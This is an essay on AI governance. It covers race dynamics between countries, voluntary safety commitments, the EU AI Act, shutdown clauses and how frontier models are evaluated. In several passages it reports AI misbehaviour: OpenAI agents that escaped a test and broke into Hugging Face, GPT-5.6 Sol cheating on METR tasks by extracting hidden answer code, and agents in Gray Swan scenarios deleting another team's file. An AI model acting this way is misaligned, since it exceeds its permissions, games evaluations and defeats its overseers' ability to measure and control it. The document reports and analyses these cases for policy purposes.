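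Eradicating polio depends on the weakest participant, because as long as the virus circulates in one country, the others have to keep vaccinating. The same is true of containing an AI system that could copy itself around the world, and of keeping dangerous model weights unpublished, since a single release makes them available to everyone. Only countries with strong AI developers can cause these failures. There are few such countries today, but falling costs will add more. If all of them want to prevent a failure, they are in a stag hunt, a situation in which each will do its part if it expects the others to, so they mainly need reassurance. A country that doesn't care will need money, help or pressure from the others.

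Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, and each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Reporting AI incidents poses the same problem, as does routinely updating computers that attackers could use to reach other targets. Each incident report helps other countries' defenders a little, but the country that makes it bears the embarrassment.

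Barrett covers mutual restraint and common standards in separate chapters. Slowing a race requires restraint. Agreeing on a format for test results is more like agreeing on international time, where each country gains from following whatever the others follow. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models themselves behave in such situations, similarly treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and standard-setting as a coordination game. Governments can therefore make progress on formats and shared repairs even if they never manage to slow the race.

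### What makes cooperation easier

Governments can try to change the conditions that make cooperation hard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The same conditions apply to the two countries in the first example.

Five conditions make cooperation easier. One is high trust, a strong expectation that the other side will be careful too. The other four concern payoffs. Cooperation is easier when mutual caution brings a large benefit, when a country loses little by being careful alone, when it gains little by rushing alone, and when a mutual rush hurts everyone. Trust and payoffs reinforce each other, because a country that sees its rival would gain little by cheating has less reason to suspect it.

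Sharing the prize is one way to change the payoffs. In the example where the damage was 1, second place was worth 2 and rushing raised a country's expected prize by 2. If the winner promised to share enough to make second place worth 7, rushing would raise it by only 0.75, which is less than the damage, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Countries at the frontier therefore have a selfish reason to share AI's benefits, if their rivals believe the promise.

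Being first may also matter less than governments think. As Askell and colleagues point out, companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer and avoid its mistakes, and some research finds that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Open-weight models already match the best closed ones within months. If countries that develop AI slightly later get nearly the same benefits, they have little reason to rush.

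In established industries, customers, courts and regulators punish companies that cut corners. Even self-regulation seems to work better when a regulator backs it. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body that has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can impose penalties. Experts generally rate that scheme above the chemical industry's programme, which had no such backing. States have no regulator above them, so an agreement between them must rely more on the other conditions.

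### Other ways to stay safe

Some critics think these examples misdescribe what governments want, because governments care more about being ahead than about how well they do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ measures how fierce the rivalry is. In this model, a country that slows down alone immediately loses security, so each country cuts its safety work to the minimum.

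This supports the second premise because it gives a reason to expect too little safety from countries acting alone. It is weaker as an argument against agreements. If ψ is 1, two countries that slow down by the same amount lose nothing, because the gap between them doesn't change. The formula also leaves out the risk of a disaster that would ruin both countries, which is the main reason to slow down.

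Another proposal is that the more careful country should win. A country with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing, without having to trust anyone. The race models partly support this, since a larger lead makes the leader safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. But the country behind may keep racing when the leader pauses. Suppose the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model has an 88% chance of winning if both race. It would rather pause, even against a racing rival, once it thinks a disaster is about 1.35 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the less careful country a 38% chance of finishing first.

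Real leads are also short, and spies could shorten them further by stealing a model. Being ahead doesn't make a developer careful, either. OpenAI was one of the leading companies when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had restarted its hacking tests within days of a related failure.

Fear alone may not hold countries back, even though governments don't want to lose control of their own systems and companies don't want to pay for accidents. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in human extinction, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. The threat of lawsuits is limited too, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the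 company, it has little financial reason to care whether the damage is a hundred times worse.

Fear restrains a country acting alone only if its own caution makes it safer. In the two-country example, caution doesn't make a country safer if its rival is rushing, because one rushing country causes as much damage as two. If each rushing country caused its own separate damage, and that damage exceeded 2, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the countries would need no agreement. Ordinary accidents are probably more like this, with each rushing country adding to the damage. A runaway system is more like the original example, since one might be enough to cause the disaster. So the case for an agreement is strongest for disasters of this kind, which are also the hardest to study in advance.

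Threats might also take the place of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. If a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres, and knowing this would deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

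Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that such threats could slow a race but doubt that they could stop AI progress permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over a project that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were plainly improving at an explosive rate.

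Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because threats can't deter what nobody intends. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings before each step of escalation, more openness about data centres and building them far from cities. Rivals would have to work out much of this together. A milder threat may be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect that a rival will resume racing can sustain pacing without sabotage.

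Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If rivals believe this too, they have reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow the democracy they set out to protect.

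The paper concludes that states face a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is far better than racing. Its table seems to print two of the payoffs in the wrong order. Going by the text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even patchy verification could be enough.

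The argument works against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. It has less force against ordinary competition, in which AI gradually strengthens a country's economy and army, and Katzke and Futerman accept that countries will keep seeking a general lead in technology. Not everyone in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) expects a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues there that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, countries have less to gain by racing and less reason to attack a country that does.

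A country can also prepare for the worst without winning the AI race, threatening rivals or negotiating with them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology moves. A country would then lose less by being careful alone, which is one of Askell and colleagues' conditions, but resilience helps little against a disaster that would kill everyone.

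### What governments believe

No model can show which game countries are in, because that depends on how much damage their leaders expect. Talk of a race is common in the United States. A congressional commission proposed in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also think that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes leaders less likely to make sacrifices for the sake of caution.

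Roussel and colleagues see growing fear of AI in opinion polls, the summit at Bletchley Park, the new government testing institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by surrendering a lead in AI. The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026 is more recent evidence that both governments see some shared danger, although agreeing to talk commits neither to slowing down.

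Countries can end up in a race because they disagree about the danger. Suppose that one country in the first example expects damage of 3 and the other expects 1. The second will rush whatever the first does. The first would prefer that both be careful, but it can see that the second won't be, so it rushes too. Evidence about the danger might help if the second country has reason to believe it. A promise from the first country would change nothing, and neither would inspections.

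## Shared norms: what states and companies have agreed

A promise to be careful is not enough to reassure a rival that has reason to doubt it. Governments and companies have still made many promises about frontier AI, some of which constrain them far more than others.

The leaders who signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, posted by the President of the Republic of Finland, agreed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Few people would object to that, and it is hard to see how anyone could be caught breaching it. Such a statement becomes a working norm when it meets four conditions. It names who bears the duty, so that no company or ministry can assume the rule is for somebody else. It covers a specific act. There is a way to tell when the duty-holder has failed, preferably without relying on its own word. Failure has a consequence, such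 as a fine, a lost contract or bad publicity.

If a group of governments told developers to test their models carefully, no developer could be sure it had complied, and no critic could show that it hadn't. Suppose instead that the governments required any company selling a model in their countries to let outside evaluators test it for 30 days and to publish the evaluators' summary on release day, and barred sales until the company had done both. That rule passes all four tests, since anyone online could see whether the summary was missing. It would not settle whether the evaluators' tests were any good, which is a harder problem.

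Most of the norms that states and companies have agreed so far are duties, usually to test a model, disclose what it can do, be able to shut it down and report serious incidents. Red lines instead forbid a use or behaviour of AI outright. Duties tend to leave evidence, such as a test report, while a forbidden act may stay secret. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The parties and the forbidden act are clear enough, but the two countries named no penalty and neither lets the other inspect its command systems. The agreement may hold anyway, because few generals would want a machine to make that decision.

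Some red lines can't work without duties to test AI systems and report the results. For example, a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission can't be enforced unless someone tests systems for that ability.

### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

Companies made their strongest promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI never did. Governments took on no obligations under the commitments.

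Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and state what it would do if it couldn't. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case.

The commitments name the companies and set a clear deadline, so it is easy to check who published, but they contain no penalty for those that didn't. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such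 as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight companies that failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

Companies did less to keep their promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks and finds that only eight set conditions for halting development. Those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all but Cohere's did set conditions for halting a release.

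It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's framework at the time set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft rated the risk as high if a model gave meaningful help either to someone with a science degree making a known weapon or to an expert making a new one. These thresholds describe much the same danger, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a model's help was meaningful. xAI preferred numerical measures, but said it "may utilize" them.

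*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Most companies could have written much better frameworks by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

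Companies have sometimes done better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74%. This may be partly because the forum publishes technical guides that help its members comply. The paper also found that the first companies to sign scored better than those that joined two months later, and suggests that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the promises may have mostly described what these companies already did.

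### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The campaign asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning outright prohibitions, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

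No government signed, though several former heads of state did. Some senior staff at AI companies also signed as individuals, including Anthropic's chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief scientist. The organisations that signed include Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which three months later still hadn't published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

The campaign doesn't commit its supporters to any particular red line. Its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, offers examples and leaves the wording to diplomats and scientists. Some of the examples are fairly clear, such as a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. Others would be difficult to apply, such as a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. That line depends on how quickly defenders work, so whether a model crosses it could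 change from one year to the next.

The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is some evidence of common ground, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. It is also much easier to agree that hacking needs a limit than to decide what that limit should be.

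The organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 as a precedent that has all four parts of a working norm. It specifies which states are bound, forbids them to make, hold or use the weapons, provides for inspections, and lets the other members suspend a violator's rights or take the case to the United Nations. Its members have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, but inspectors established that it had.

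The campaign set a fairly modest target for the end of 2026. Either the UN General Assembly would welcome a list of red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would launch talks on a treaty. The two main texts that leaders signed in autumn 2026 take neither step and contain no prohibitions, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

### The call for control and the Paris Declaration

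In the September call, the leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies. The leaders did not promise to make testing mandatory in their own countries, although they could have.

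The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The European Commission, whose President signed for it, was the only signatory with strong powers over the leading developers. The leaders of several EU members, including Germany and Spain, also signed.

Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Declaration. This time companies signed too. The text that the Government of the Netherlands posted contains three commitments:

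- **Evaluation:** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and build a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down.
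- **Warning:** The signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers safe channels for raising concerns.

The wording is firmer on some points than on others. The developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of a common classification and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

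The versions posted by different governments differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the matters needing urgent results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The difference matters because verification is the part of any AI agreement that governments find hardest to accept.

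The list of signatories changed as well. On 9 November, Canada listed six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Dutch list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia are on both lists, while Japan's Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. France, Japan and the United Kingdom joined after staying out of the September call, but 15 of the 20 countries behind that call, including Germany, aren't on the Paris list.

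The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, whereas in the Seoul commitments companies had promised to set their own limits and to stop if they couldn't stay within them. The declaration is stronger than the Seoul commitments on incidents and on what happens inside a company before release.

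### What would count as breaking the shutdown promise

The promise to be able to shut models down is one of the most concrete in the declaration, so it is a fair one to test. The developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any model operations "within their control", which include training runs and models that only a developer's own staff use, as well as released models.

The duty applies to "developers of frontier models", a term the declaration doesn't define. It clearly covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Synthesia makes videos with AI-generated presenters, and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models, so either could say it doesn't develop frontier models.

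The required act is also open to interpretation. In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when something goes wrong. A train's air brakes, for example, clamp on if the air pressure drops. A model with such a fail-safe would stop whenever its monitoring system failed. A button that an alert employee has to press is a weaker safeguard, and the examples in the text, which include "restrictions" and "pauses", are weaker still. A company that could only block individual users might claim to have complied.

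The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of a model on other people's machines. This is reasonable for open weights, because Mistral can't switch off a model that a stranger has downloaded. But the phrase also excludes a model that has copied itself to computers elsewhere, which is when people would most want a shutdown to work.

The clause requires a developer to have a mechanism but does not require its use. OpenAI would probably have complied with it before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing published suggests that the models behind the agents had left OpenAI's computers, so the company could presumably have cut them off. Its staff saw a warning on 27 June and decided that the test could continue.

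A tighter clause might require that a named executive be able to stop every copy of a model on the company's computers within 15 minutes, that staff halt any agent found in an outside system without permission, and that an outside observer watch an unannounced drill twice a year. The numbers are only illustrations, but the two versions would treat the same events very differently:

| What happens | The clause as signed | The tighter clause |
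|---|---|---|
| A developer has no way to halt a training run | Broken, but outsiders may never know | Broken, and the first drill reveals it |
| A shutdown control exists, but nobody has tried it | Probably kept | Broken once a drill is overdue |
| A drill stops most copies and misses a few | Unclear | Broken |
| Staff find agents in another company's network and let them continue | Kept | Broken |
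| A stranger runs downloaded weights | Not covered | Not covered |

Developers would have fair objections to the tighter clause. Pausing training leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, although the developer can resume from the last saved copy. Stopping a released model cuts off every hospital and business that relies on it. A sensible rule would therefore let a company pause one group of agents before stopping a whole service, and limit drills on released models to a small share of users.

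One of the red lines campaign's examples, the "termination principle", addresses the same danger by banning the development of AI systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of them. A developer whose model escaped to machines around the world might have kept its Paris promise, because it could still turn off its own servers, but it would plainly have crossed this red line. The red line is harder to check, though, because testers can watch a shutdown drill but would struggle to show in advance that a model couldn't escape.

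### Rules that reach abroad through the market

The European Union has imposed similar duties, backed by penalties, without waiting for other governments to agree. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All these companies must document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, as Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

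A Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. That is more specific than anything in the Seoul text, although each developer still chooses its own levels.

According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a developer to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The developer must give the people in those jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. A regulator investigating an accident can then ask the person who held the relevant job what they knew.

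Measured by the four tests, the European rules are well ahead of the other texts:

| Text | Who must act | What they must do | How a breach would show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 named companies | Publish a framework; stop if risks exceed their own thresholds | A missing framework is obvious, a crossed threshold is not | None stated |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Governments in general | Agree on enforceable prohibitions | The end of 2026 passes without an agreement | None |
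| Call for Control, 2026 | Companies and governments in general | Test models, coordinate standards, share incident reports | Not stated | None |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Named companies and governments | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Largely left to future standards | None stated |
| EU AI Act and Code | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties if the model has systemic risk | All: document models and inform businesses that build on them. Systemic risk only: also evaluate, reduce risks, secure models, report serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | Orders, fines, removal from the market |

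Google and Meta didn't sign in Paris, but both have legal duties in Europe. Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused to, but it is still bound by the Act. Other countries can also set legal requirements for companies that want to sell there. South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, and *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, advises companies to check that they comply before launching a product there.

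Such rules can improve a model for everyone. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model or repairs a weakness to comply with EU rules, users in Brazil benefit too. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. It works best for duties that apply to the model itself. It works less well for a duty to label chatbots, because a company can easily add the label only for European users.

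Enforcement is still limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. That is about one staff member for each company that has received an information request. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the first requests went out on 24 August and that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that its own staff might miss.

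Much of that evidence still comes from the developers. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, protested in the summer that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Officials later said that OpenAI had told them shortly before the post appeared.

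A large fine may not deter a developer that expects to escape notice. For a company with a yearly turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% comes to €1.2 billion. If the chance of detection is one in four, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €300 million, and a company that stood to gain more than that from an early release might take the risk. Removing the model from the European market would be a heavier penalty, but it would also harm the European businesses that rely on the model.

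Even with more staff, the EU couldn't replace an international agreement. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama model that could handle images. Europeans then lose the product but remain exposed to anyone who misuses it elsewhere. A company with no business in Europe has little reason to fear a European fine. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it doesn't restrict what the American or Chinese armed forces build. Its exemption for research may cover the internal tests in which this summer's agents escaped. A developer's own government may also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

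The Commission seems to think its own law isn't enough. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. European rules can secure testing and reporting from companies that want European customers, but they can't give the American or Chinese government any assurance about the other's laboratories.

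### Cheap talk, and how promises harden

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that doesn't itself change anyone's payoffs. Critics think most voluntary AI norms are cheap talk. In the two-country example, when rushing causes damage of 3, both countries do best if both are careful. But a country learns very little from its rival's promise of caution, because a rival that secretly plans to rush would make the same promise. That rival gets 5 if the country believes the promise and is careful, and only 3 if the country rushes too.

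The record since Seoul supports the critics. Eight companies missed a deadline they had publicly accepted, and the commitments gave nobody the power to enforce it. Mistral, one of the eight, went on to sign the Paris Declaration. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September call but thought calls weren't enough. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) demanded licences, legal liability for companies, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Each of these would attach a penalty to breaking a promise. President Trump had just told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so penalties for American developers would have to come from Congress, the states, the courts or foreign markets.

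Defenders of voluntary norms reply that such norms often develop into law. METR, a small non-profit, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. The Seoul signatories took up the idea eight months later. By the end of 2025 it was part of the EU's Code and of a California law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The proposal became a legal duty in about two years, which is very quick for legislation, and lawmakers had documents from a dozen companies to work from.

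Laws that build on companies' voluntary frameworks can inherit the weaknesses of those frameworks, though. Stelling and colleagues found the voluntary frameworks too vague, and California still leaves developers to define their own thresholds. Because developers must follow whatever they write, they have a reason to write as little as possible. Governments could limit this problem by setting some minimum content, as the EU's Code does by requiring measurable risk levels.

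Promises can also become contract terms. A health ministry, for example, could buy only from developers that publish their test results, without needing a treaty or a new law. But a powerful customer, including a government, may want a norm removed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American Department of War, according to the red lines campaign. The refusal put a large contract at risk, which made it more than a statement of principle. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits.

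The last route is through the courts. When a judge is deciding whether a company took reasonable care, the precautions its industry has accepted are useful evidence. In a 1932 American case, the owner of two tugboats had to pay for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry radios. A developer that has publicly promised a shutdown mechanism would find it even harder to argue that one was unnecessary.

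Regulators can punish a broken promise directly if it misled customers. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission settled charges that Facebook had deceived users by breaking privacy promises, most of which the company had made voluntarily. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that settlement.

This is still largely a prospect for frontier AI. The governments that signed in Paris recognised a need for laws on who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but they set no date for passing any. Laws limited to large-scale damage would also not help the host of a small Austrian website who had to clean up after OpenAI's agents.

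## What makes an evaluation serious

A law can make a developer test its models and publish the results, but the tests may still be too poor to be useful. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations produce a score for ranking models, which is enough to help a customer choose between two chatbots. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what the score measures, how far off it could be, and whether the tester was free to report bad news.

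### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. About two weeks later, agents of that model and one other OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. A central question in the evaluation was whether the model could fully automate AI research and development. If AI could build its own successors, its abilities might grow too quickly for people to check them.

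An evaluation supports conclusions only about the question it was designed to answer. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR didn't check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's own thresholds or whether it was well behaved, so the result does not establish that the model is safe in general.

Nobody can directly measure a model's ability to automate research, so METR instead measured the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. The construct validity of this measure (whether it measures what it is said to measure) is open to doubt, because research takes judgement as well as coding. METR has since added more open-ended work to its tests, including a task that asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated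 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to such results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, so the model would still fail half of all tasks of that length. If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, because each doubling in length counts as an equal step on the curve.

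Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Without it, a model may fail only because it refuses the task or because the tester's software gives it clumsy tools. OpenAI gave METR a version of its model without the usual guardrails as well as the final version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software.

The trouble came with scoring. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

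| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A sound method for calculating 95% confidence intervals captures the true value about 95 times in 100. The intervals account for chance, but not for mistakes in deciding what counts as success. The highest estimate is also far longer than any task in the test. In the earlier example, if cheating raised the model's score on 16-hour tasks from 20% to 60%, its horizon would rise from four hours to about 50.

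Evaluators find cheating by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did at each step. A program that checked only the final answers would have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as skill. METR reported all three estimates and wrote that none was robust, whereas a ranking might have listed only the 11.3 hours. METR still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

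METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. But METR couldn't have learned by questioning a model from outside how OpenAI's staff would respond to the warning they received the next day, two weeks before the break-in.

### What different tests can show

METR's test measured capability. A capability test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that anyone will ask it to or that it would do so unprompted.

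Propensity evaluations measure how a model is likely to behave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The company gives agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These rates apply to situations the testers thought of, and a model may behave differently in others.

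Safeguard tests measure how well a model's safeguards stop people from getting harmful help. In Gray Swan's tests, 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, and 6.2% got past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

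Real attackers differ greatly in skill, though. In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, about 133 times each on average. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a safeguard would hold up against the most skilled attackers, who are the ones governments worry about.

An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers might give one group the model and another only internet search, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Suppose 40% succeed with the model and 30% without it. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so even with 200 volunteers, researchers couldn't rule out that the model made no difference. Larger studies take longer, and a stronger model may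 be released before they finish. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to grow a dangerous germ, so they use a harmless substitute and argue that the result also applies to the dangerous one.

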